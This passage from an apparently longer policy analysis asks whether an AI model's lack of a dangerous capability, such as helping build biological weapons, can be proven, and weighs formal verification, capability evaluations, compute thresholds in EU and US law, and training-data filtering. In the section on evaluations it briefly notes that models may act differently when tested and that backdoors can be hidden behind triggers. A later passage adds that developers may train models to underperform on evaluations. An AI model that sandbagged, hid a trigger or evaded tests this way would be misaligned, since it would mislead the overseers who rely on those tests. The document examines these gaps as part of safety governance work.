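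Calculating these probabilities would require a model of people, including their skills, money and persistence, and a model of laboratories, where experiments can fail for undocumented reasons. The specification must list the tools connected to *M*, because a model that can search the web or control lab equipment can do more than one that only writes text. It must also state what people can use instead of *M*. As other AI models improve, the same *M* provides less additional help, so a proof written this year might not apply next year.

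Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable. Instead of predicting what people will do, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must consider. This could work for a robot that has to avoid pedestrians, since the world model can let them walk in any direction up to a certain speed. It works less well for the weapon claim, because the set of everything a person could physically do includes building the weapon without help. To exclude that behaviour, someone has to specify what people know and could find out, which is the difficult part.

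Later fine-tuning makes the claim even harder to prove. If the weights are public or stolen, the claim has to cover every modified version of *M* that an attacker could make. Without a limit on the attacker's budget, the attacker could replace all the weights, so the claim would be about every network of that size. If the budget is limited, the result depends on the attacker's data. Someone who already has a complete manual can train *M* to recite it, but *M* then adds little to what the manual provides.

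One could instead require that the model never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this would require a reliable way to read a model's beliefs, and that "harm" has disputed borderline cases. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but applying them to the weapon claim would still require a world model. A rule about beliefs would also allow the model to give harmful help when it doesn't recognise what the help is for.

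### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro write that anyone who wants an AI that "never invents bioweapons" must run only versions that provably obey this requirement. They support their general position with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A safety property that has no proof therefore fails in some situation that satisfies the axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that there must be a way to violate the property, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may find it.

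The absence of a dangerous capability can in principle be proven or disproven for a finite machine with a complete formal description, if that absence is stated as an exact property. Checking every state would either prove that the property holds or find a counterexample.

But the theorem applies only to statements in a formal language, and nobody has yet written the weapon claim in one. A proof about the physical world also needs axioms that describe it, and those axioms may leave something out. Suppose they state that a laboratory keeps a virus in a freezer, but not whether the freezer is locked. Then nobody can prove from them that a visitor can't take the virus, because the axioms are consistent with a visitor taking it. The real freezer may be locked, so the missing proof shows that the description is incomplete but doesn't show whether the laboratory is secure.

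A proof can also exist but be too long to use. For example, nobody could write down or check a proof that listed all of the roughly 10^2406 possible 512-token prompts for a language model. Shorter proofs cover many inputs at once, but they may not exist for every safe network. If the complexity classes NP and coNP differ, as is widely believed, the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks implies that no proof system has reasonably short proofs for all the networks that satisfy their specifications.

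Finding a violation may be just as impractical. The claim "no two files have the same hash" is false, because there are infinitely many files and only finitely many hashes. Commitments still work because two files with the same hash are impractical to find. A system can therefore be secure in practice even when the corresponding absolute claim is false. Tegmark and Omohundro could reply that a much more capable AI might discover a shortcut, and nobody has proven that none exists.

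Their argument therefore supports demanding proofs wherever an exact specification and a manageable proof are possible. It doesn't show that either is possible for the weapon claim.

### Designing systems so that they can be verified

In an online discussion of these proposals, Omohundro responds to the objection that general software can't be verified. He says nobody needs to verify it, because engineers can design each system so that it can be proven safe. This is a good answer to the undecidability theorems, which concern algorithms that must handle every program.

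A trained language model, however, wasn't designed for verification. Omohundro accepts that trying to limit the behaviour of large transformers may not work. He would instead apply provable contracts to the programs and control policies that an untrusted AI proposes.

The proof is then about a single output. If that output is a program that controls a pump, the rule might be that the pressure stays below a limit, and the AI can prove that its program obeys it. For an answer to a biology question, the rule would be that the text doesn't help anyone make a weapon, so the gatekeeper would still need the same specification of what counts as help to check each answer.

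Tegmark and Omohundro also describe protections outside the model. In their scenario, adapted from another group's overview of AI risks, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. The laboratory's DNA synthesizer and the drones could be built to operate only with a proof of safety. Such machines could stop an attack even if the model helped design the virus, but a proof about a synthesizer doesn't show that the model can't design one.

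### Guaranteed safe AI and weaker guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* places Tegmark and Omohundro's plan in a wider family of approaches. Each combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier provides evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a formal proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

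Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10. These are some of the levels:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 1 | Results of improvised tests |
| 4 | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 6 | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on what it has missed after a finite time |
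| 9 | A reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees. The difference between levels 6 and 8 matters greatly for language models, because a search that will eventually cover 10^2406 prompts covers almost none of them in any realistic amount of time.

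Even a level-9 guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a way to account for errors in it. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps of a system's operation, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For ε = 0.1%, this bound is about 90% after 100 steps but 37% after 1,000. Someone also has to justify the value of ε by means other than the proof.

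The framework also has levels for world models. At level 1, the world model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody understands. At level 3, experts have fully audited it, and at level 4, it comes with a proof that it is a valid simplification of the laws of physics. A system can combine levels, for example by using rigorous models for its sensors and weaker ones for society. The weapon claim depends on both biology and society. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the most rigorous kind of model won't be possible for social phenomena, and that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physics.

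They respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that any other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, usually unstated. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last reply seems weaker, because an attacker needs to predict the result of only one plan, while a proof of safety has to cover all of them.

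Their examples include a system that screens DNA orders. It would accept useful sequences and reject those usable to make pathogens or toxins, based on a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. A more modest example is a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means an agreed list of sequences, an engineer can specify the check exactly, as a string comparison. But that check would miss dangerous sequences that aren't on the list, and detecting those requires the biological model.

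A commenter on a 2024 outline of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan suggests, as an exercise, writing a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory that block unsafe outcomes without blocking legitimate research. The commenter, who had declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, supports the research programme but expects the world model and specification to fail in practice, and would combine formal verification with experiments and tests.

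### Proofs about symbols and claims about the world

Critics of both papers object that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, where the dangers are. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the landing software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but the tool did not guarantee a successful landing. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the failure risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

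The critics also doubt that anyone could build the necessary biological models soon. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell with about two billion atoms for 20 minutes of the cell's life. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for weeks. The model would also need data about the body's initial state. Mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at the same resolution would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

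These figures show that simulating a body atom by atom is infeasible, but a proof doesn't always need a simulation. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring. Without friction, its total energy *E* is constant. The energy stored in the spring is ½*kx*², where *k* is the spring's stiffness and *x* is the distance from the resting position. Since this energy can't exceed *E*, *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*). With *E* = 1 joule and *k* = 200 newtons per metre, the limit is 10 centimetres, however long the weight keeps moving.

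A proof of this kind needs a simple quantity that limits everything the system can do. Nobody has identified such a quantity for the effect of advice on an attacker. Omohundro says he agrees with most of the specific criticisms but draws different conclusions. He mainly wants to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, for example by proving that software has no security holes and that hardware doesn't leak secret keys. Those properties are much easier to specify than the absence of a capability.

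Another criticism is that weaker guarantees don't make the modelling much easier. Showing that a synthesizer has at most a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen requires nearly the same biological model as showing that it has no chance. A 1% chance might also be unacceptable for a machine that runs every day. Omohundro accepts that complete guarantees are often impossible for systems that involve chance. He adds that an adversary may be able to influence events that the model treats as random. For example, engineers can estimate how often steel beams fail, but the estimate is wrong if someone tampers with the beams during manufacture. The formal model therefore has to include possible attacks on its assumptions.

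Critics also ask how a user would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them or the chatbot they are using online. Attestation partly solves this problem, but it depends on trusting the manufacturer and on physical security, so the critics are right that such proofs can't replace inspections.

### An unknown flaw in somebody else's server

One commenter in the discussion, who favours proof-carrying code, raised a problem with software. A developer can prove that a program has no buffer overflows (a common type of security flaw) or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But the program might send a remote database server a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an undiscovered flaw. To prove that the program never causes such harm, the checker would need to know about every system the program might contact, including each system's undiscovered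 flaws.

The first two properties depend only on the program and its own hardware, while the third also depends on other people's systems. A program that never communicates can't trigger the flaw, but most useful work requires communication.

A partial solution is to divide the responsibility. The developer proves that the program sends only requests in an agreed format, and the server's owner proves that the server handles every such request safely. Neither proof requires a model of the whole internet. This fits Omohundro's plan to make infrastructure robust instead of predicting what an AI will do to it.

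The same solution doesn't work for a biological weapon, because nobody can redesign the human body so that it provably withstands every virus. Synthesizers and laboratories can have stricter controls, but a full proof would also have to cover people passing on information or using unregistered equipment.

### What undecidability rules out

Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem to argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) that nobody can build a general test for harmful AI. They define a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that returns "true" if running program *R* on data *D* will harm humans, then suppose that an algorithm computes this function for every program and all data.

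The rest of the proof works like the one for Rice's theorem. A program called HaltHarm runs any program *T* on input *I* and then carries out a procedure that harms humans. It reaches that procedure only if *T* halts, so the algorithm for Harm would solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containing a superintelligent AI is also incomputable, because it requires knowing whether the AI would cause harm.

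The proof assumes that running *T* is harmless in itself. It also assumes that "harming humans" has a clear meaning, so the problem would remain undecidable even if everyone agreed on a definition of harm.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that the result holds only for arbitrary programs. Like Rice's theorem, it does not rule out proofs about particular systems. Nor does it rule out a cautious gatekeeper, which could reject HaltHarm simply because it contains a harmful procedure. The result is therefore a smaller obstacle to proving the weapon claim than the missing specification.

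### How developers judge dangerous capabilities

In practice, AI developers set capability thresholds and use tests and expert judgement to decide whether a model has crossed them. They often publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic introduced one set of thresholds, its AI Safety Levels, in 2023. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe them, a level-2 model might give some instructions for building a biological weapon, but the instructions are unreliable or offer no significant improvement over search engines and textbooks. A level-3 model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with those sources.

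This threshold resembles the formula that compares a person's chances with and without *M*, but it uses the word "substantially" instead of ε. Experts have to decide which tests are relevant and how large an improvement is substantial, so two groups could reach different conclusions from the same test results without either making a logical error. A proof checker, by contrast, accepts or rejects a proof by fixed rules.

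The tests also cover only some of the people and methods that the claim is about. Suppose 50 novices use a model to attempt a difficult laboratory task and all of them fail. If they are a random sample of novices, this shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate among novices is below about 6%. Lowering this limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 participants with no successes. For safety, the task would have to be a harmless substitute for making a weapon, so experts would have to judge how well results on it predict success at the real task. The result might not apply to a trained biologist, or to a group that keeps trying for years.

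Expert testers can look for weaknesses, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A refusal in a test shows only that a particular prompt didn't work, not that the model lacks the knowledge. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. Cryptographers have shown that someone can hide behaviours in a model that no efficient test can find unless the tester knows the trigger.

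A judgement that a model is below a threshold therefore rests on evidence about that model with the tools and prompts the testers used. This evidence can be strong enough to justify a release, especially if several independent groups have seriously tried and failed to find the capability. But it doesn't prove that the capability is absent, and new tools, better prompts or fine-tuning can make the results out of date.

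## Using provable limits on compute and data as stand-ins for capability

Nobody can prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, so lawmakers rely on a measurable stand-in for capability, usually the amount of computation used to train the model.

### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Commission has been able to impose fines for violations since August 2026. An amendment that year delayed other parts of the Act but, according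 to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), not these duties.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but must supply the evidence. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

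*California SB 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Any developer above it must publish a report on each new model it releases and inform the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments.

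New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same $500 million revenue test, but developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

### What counts towards the total

The European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Providers can leave out:

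- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work;
- experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them;
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory;
- the training of a larger model whose outputs the new model learns from.

SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Its definition does not mention synthetic data or models that learn from other models.

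Developers count their own training compute. The EU lets them choose their method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOPs in good faith for a model that used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

A verified FLOP count would remove most of this uncertainty, but it wouldn't settle every legal question. For example, a forward pass counts if it generates private training data but not if it is part of an evaluation, and a computation graph shows only which operations ran, not why the developer ran them. The simplest solution is to count everything and accept that the total will be too high. California's Department of Technology may have to consider such questions, because SB 53 requires it to recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, aiming to make them verifiable by outsiders.

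### The inference from compute to capability

A provable compute limit protects against a dangerous capability *K* only if the following inference holds: a model trained with fewer than *C* FLOPs probably doesn't have *K*. As a formula, for models trained at time *t*:

P(*K*, given compute below *C*) ≤ ε

The EU presumes that models trained with more than *C* compute are highly capable, but this doesn't imply that models below *C* are safe. The EU can also designate smaller models because some of them may be dangerous too.

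Evidence for the inference comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss (its average prediction error) falls as training grows. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to over 400 models with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

With 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla scaling formula gives a loss of about 1.92 for 10^24 FLOPs, 1.85 for 10^25 and 1.80 for 10^26. More compute predictably makes a model better at predicting text, but the loss doesn't change suddenly at 10^25. The formula also doesn't show which skills a model has at a given loss.

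Predictions of particular skills are less reliable. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), Owen predicted test scores for models with ten times as much compute as those used to make the prediction. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a set of difficult tasks and 18 points for individual tasks. A dangerous capability is more like an individual task than a combined score, so the larger error is probably more relevant.

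*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is still the best available first filter. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can in principle verify it. Evaluations require a trained model and much more expert work. A compute threshold also spares small developers, since few of them can afford runs large enough to reach it. But Heim and Koessler consider compute an imperfect proxy, so they would use the threshold to decide which models regulators examine more closely, and base safety measures on evaluations and risk assessments instead.

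### Hooker's objections

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work. Her examples include Llama 3 8B (2024), which outperforms Falcon 180B (2023) although Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters.

The example is less striking if we compare compute instead of parameters. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOPs by the 6*ND* rule. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion, which takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs. Llama 3 8B, the better model, has about a twenty-second of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of its compute. That is still a large difference for models released less than a year apart, and a compute threshold between the two would have flagged only the weaker one.

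Hooker also objects that scaling laws predict loss, not the abilities that matter for safety. Owen's results partly support this objection, since predictions for individual tasks were much less accurate, though still better than chance. Defenders of thresholds can reply that a filter can work without predicting particular abilities, as long as it selects a group of models that contains most of the dangerous ones. Evaluations can then clear the others in that group.

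That reply addresses harmless models above the threshold but not dangerous ones below it, which are never evaluated. Missing dangerous models matters even more when the limit is enforced by proof, because the purpose of the limit is that models below it need no further checks.

Her third objection is that developers can improve a model after training, for example by giving it tools or letting it compute for longer before it answers. The current laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which covers only some of these improvements.

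### How the link weakens over time

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given level of capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, a tenth of the original compute is enough after ln 10 / ln *r* years.

Ho and colleagues (December 2025) and the MIRI Technical Governance Team (December 2025) discuss widely differing estimates of *r*. Estimates of overall algorithmic progress are about 3 or 6 times a year, while those for catch-up progress are between 16 and 60 times a year. Catch-up progress measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, which is the relevant rate once a model has shown a dangerous capability.

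| Reduction per year | Time until a tenth suffices | Compute needed after two years to match a 10^25 model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 16 times | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The last two rows probably shouldn't be extrapolated far, because a very small model can't store everything a large one knows. The rates also come from general benchmarks, on which scores can rise because developers train for similar tasks, so the compute needed for a model to help with a biological weapon might fall more slowly. But even if it fell by a factor of 3 each year, a threshold that was right when lawmakers chose it would be ten times too high about two years later.

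Newer models don't always use more training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025) that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. Epoch attributed the decrease to OpenAI getting more improvement per FLOP from reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from a larger initial training run, and expected it to be temporary. This is an outside estimate, since OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute.

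### Distillation and inference compute

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Suppose a company trains a teacher with 10^26 FLOPs and uses it to write 5 trillion tokens of private training data. If the teacher has 100 billion active parameters, generating the data takes about 10^24 FLOPs. Training a student with 10 billion parameters on these tokens takes another 3 × 10^23. Under the EU's rules, the student's total is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, well below the threshold, because the teacher's training doesn't count. If the company makes the data public, the total falls to 3 × 10^23.

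The European Commission says it excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. Excluding the teacher's training is harder to justify in a law about capability, since the student benefits from what the teacher learned. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 closed part of this gap by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of compute. FlexHEG's tally would count the teacher's training automatically if the log accompanied the teacher's weights and outputs.

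Inference compute also weakens the link between training compute and capability, because it increases what a finished model can achieve without changing its training total. A user who can recognise a correct solution can run the model on the same task many times and keep a correct answer. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a small model given extra inference compute with a model 14 times its size. With the same total compute, the small model did better on problems it could already solve some of the time. Extra inference compute helped little on the hardest problems, so a limit on training compute still has some effect on what a model can do.

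A regulator could limit inference compute as well, but the limit would have to cover every user of the model. Once the weights are public, users can run the model on their own hardware for as long as they like.

### Filtered training data as a proxy

Unlike a compute limit, a data rule can target a specific capability. The idea is that a model won't be able to describe how to make a biological weapon if none of its training documents explain the relevant science.

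*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filter used a list of suspicious terms to select documents that might be relevant to biological threats, then ran a trained classifier on only those documents to save compute.

The filtered models scored much lower on multiple-choice questions about science related to biological threats, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models were substantially resistant to this fine-tuning, whereas safeguards that developers add after training have usually failed within a few dozen steps.

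The attack used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the roughly 550 billion in the original training. An attacker with a larger budget or better data might recover more. The models are also small by current standards. Training them took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, roughly 1/1,700 of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, and a larger model might infer missing facts from the chemistry and biology that remain in its training data.

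In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Anthropic researchers (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. Their largest filtered model was as weak at medical text as an unfiltered one trained with about 7,000 times less compute. This is some evidence against the worry that filtering stops working at scale, although their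 models were far smaller than frontier models.

However, *Deep Ignorance* also found that filtered models could use the missing information when it was put into the prompt, and better filters can't remove this limit. A model with a search tool could find such text by itself. Filtering can therefore support a claim about what the weights contain, but what a user can do with the model also depends on the available tools and documents.

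A proof that a developer filtered its data has the same limits as any proof about a dataset's content. For example, a random sample from a billion documents could contain no flaggable documents even if the full dataset had 200,000 of them. At 1,000 tokens each, those documents would contain 200 million tokens, two-thirds of the amount used in the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models.

### What a proof adds

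Suppose a proof that a model used fewer than *C* FLOPs has a probability of at most δ of being wrong, and that a fraction ε of the models below *C* have capability *K*. The probability that a model with an accepted proof has *K* is then roughly ε, plus at most a small amount that depends on δ. If ε is 5%, reducing δ from one in a million to one in a trillion leaves that probability almost unchanged. Better cryptography makes the compute limit more certain, but it can't reduce ε, which depends on how AI models work and how people use them.

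Baker and colleagues make the same distinction for international agreements. Even if states can verify that a model took fewer than a given number of operations, they need a separate analysis to show that the rule addresses their concern.

Proving a limit on compute or data is still useful, even though the limit is only a proxy for capability. Rivals who distrust each other's reports can agree on a limit that both can check, and a regulator doesn't have to rely on a developer's own estimate. If ε is small enough, such a limit may be the best protection available.

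Enforcing the compute limit could increase ε. Researchers estimate the link between compute and capability from models whose developers had little reason to stay below a limit. Under a strict limit, developers would put more effort into distillation, better data and inference compute, and models just below *C* would become more capable than past models of the same size. An estimate of ε made before the limit would then be too low. The same could happen with a limit on data if developers reworded useful documents until the classifier accepted them.

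### Revising the threshold

The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation, to reflect improvements in algorithms or hardware. Better algorithms make a given capability possible with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Better hardware is a reason to raise it, because large runs become affordable for more developers and a fixed threshold then covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced.

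Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The European Commission takes "high-impact capabilities" to mean those of the most advanced models at the time, so a threshold for identifying them has to rise with the frontier. A threshold meant to prevent help with biological weapons has to fall, because the weapons don't become harder to make while the compute needed to train a model of a given capability shrinks. With that requirement falling by a factor of 3 a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two.

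Political pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted this to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among those priorities. In April 2026, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

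Hooker suggests a threshold that moves automatically, for example one that covers a fixed percentage of the models released each year. A developer can't prove in advance that it will stay below such a threshold, because the threshold depends on how much compute other developers use. A regulator could solve this by calculating the threshold from the previous year's models and publishing it before the year begins. Developers could then prove compliance as they would with a fixed limit, but the regulator would need reliable compute figures from the whole industry.

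### Combining compute with other criteria

Hooker also recommends an index that combines several measures of risk. The AI Act already does something similar when designating models individually, using criteria that include parameter count, dataset size and quality, benchmark results, and number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to models that may pose systemic risks. At a meeting in November 2026, the panel discussed its first work on evaluations, cyber risks, weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

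The effect of combining criteria depends on whether regulators act only when all are met or when any one is. Suppose a compute threshold flags 80% of the models that have a dangerous capability, and an evaluation detects the capability in 70% of the dangerous models it examines. If regulators evaluate only flagged models and act only on a positive result, they catch 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of the dangerous ones. If they evaluate every model and act when either criterion is met, they miss only 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, and catch the other 94%.

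The second calculation optimistically assumes that the two criteria fail independently. A developer who wants to hide a capability can both keep the training run small and train the model to do badly on the evaluation. Evaluating every model would also take far more work and place duties on many harmless models above the threshold. A compromise would be to evaluate every model above a much lower compute threshold and a random sample of those below it. The results would also show regulators how quickly ε is growing.

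SB 53 applies its full set of duties only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, which is more lenient than applying them to developers that exceed either one. This protects small companies from paperwork, but revenue has no direct connection to what a model can do. Combining compute with data filtering would be more relevant to a particular danger. For example, a rule could exempt models below 10^24 FLOPs, require proof of data filtering between 10^24 and 10^26, and require evaluations with search tools above that. Proofs could establish which category a model belongs to and whether the developer ran the filter, but the thresholds would still depend on experiments and need regular revision.
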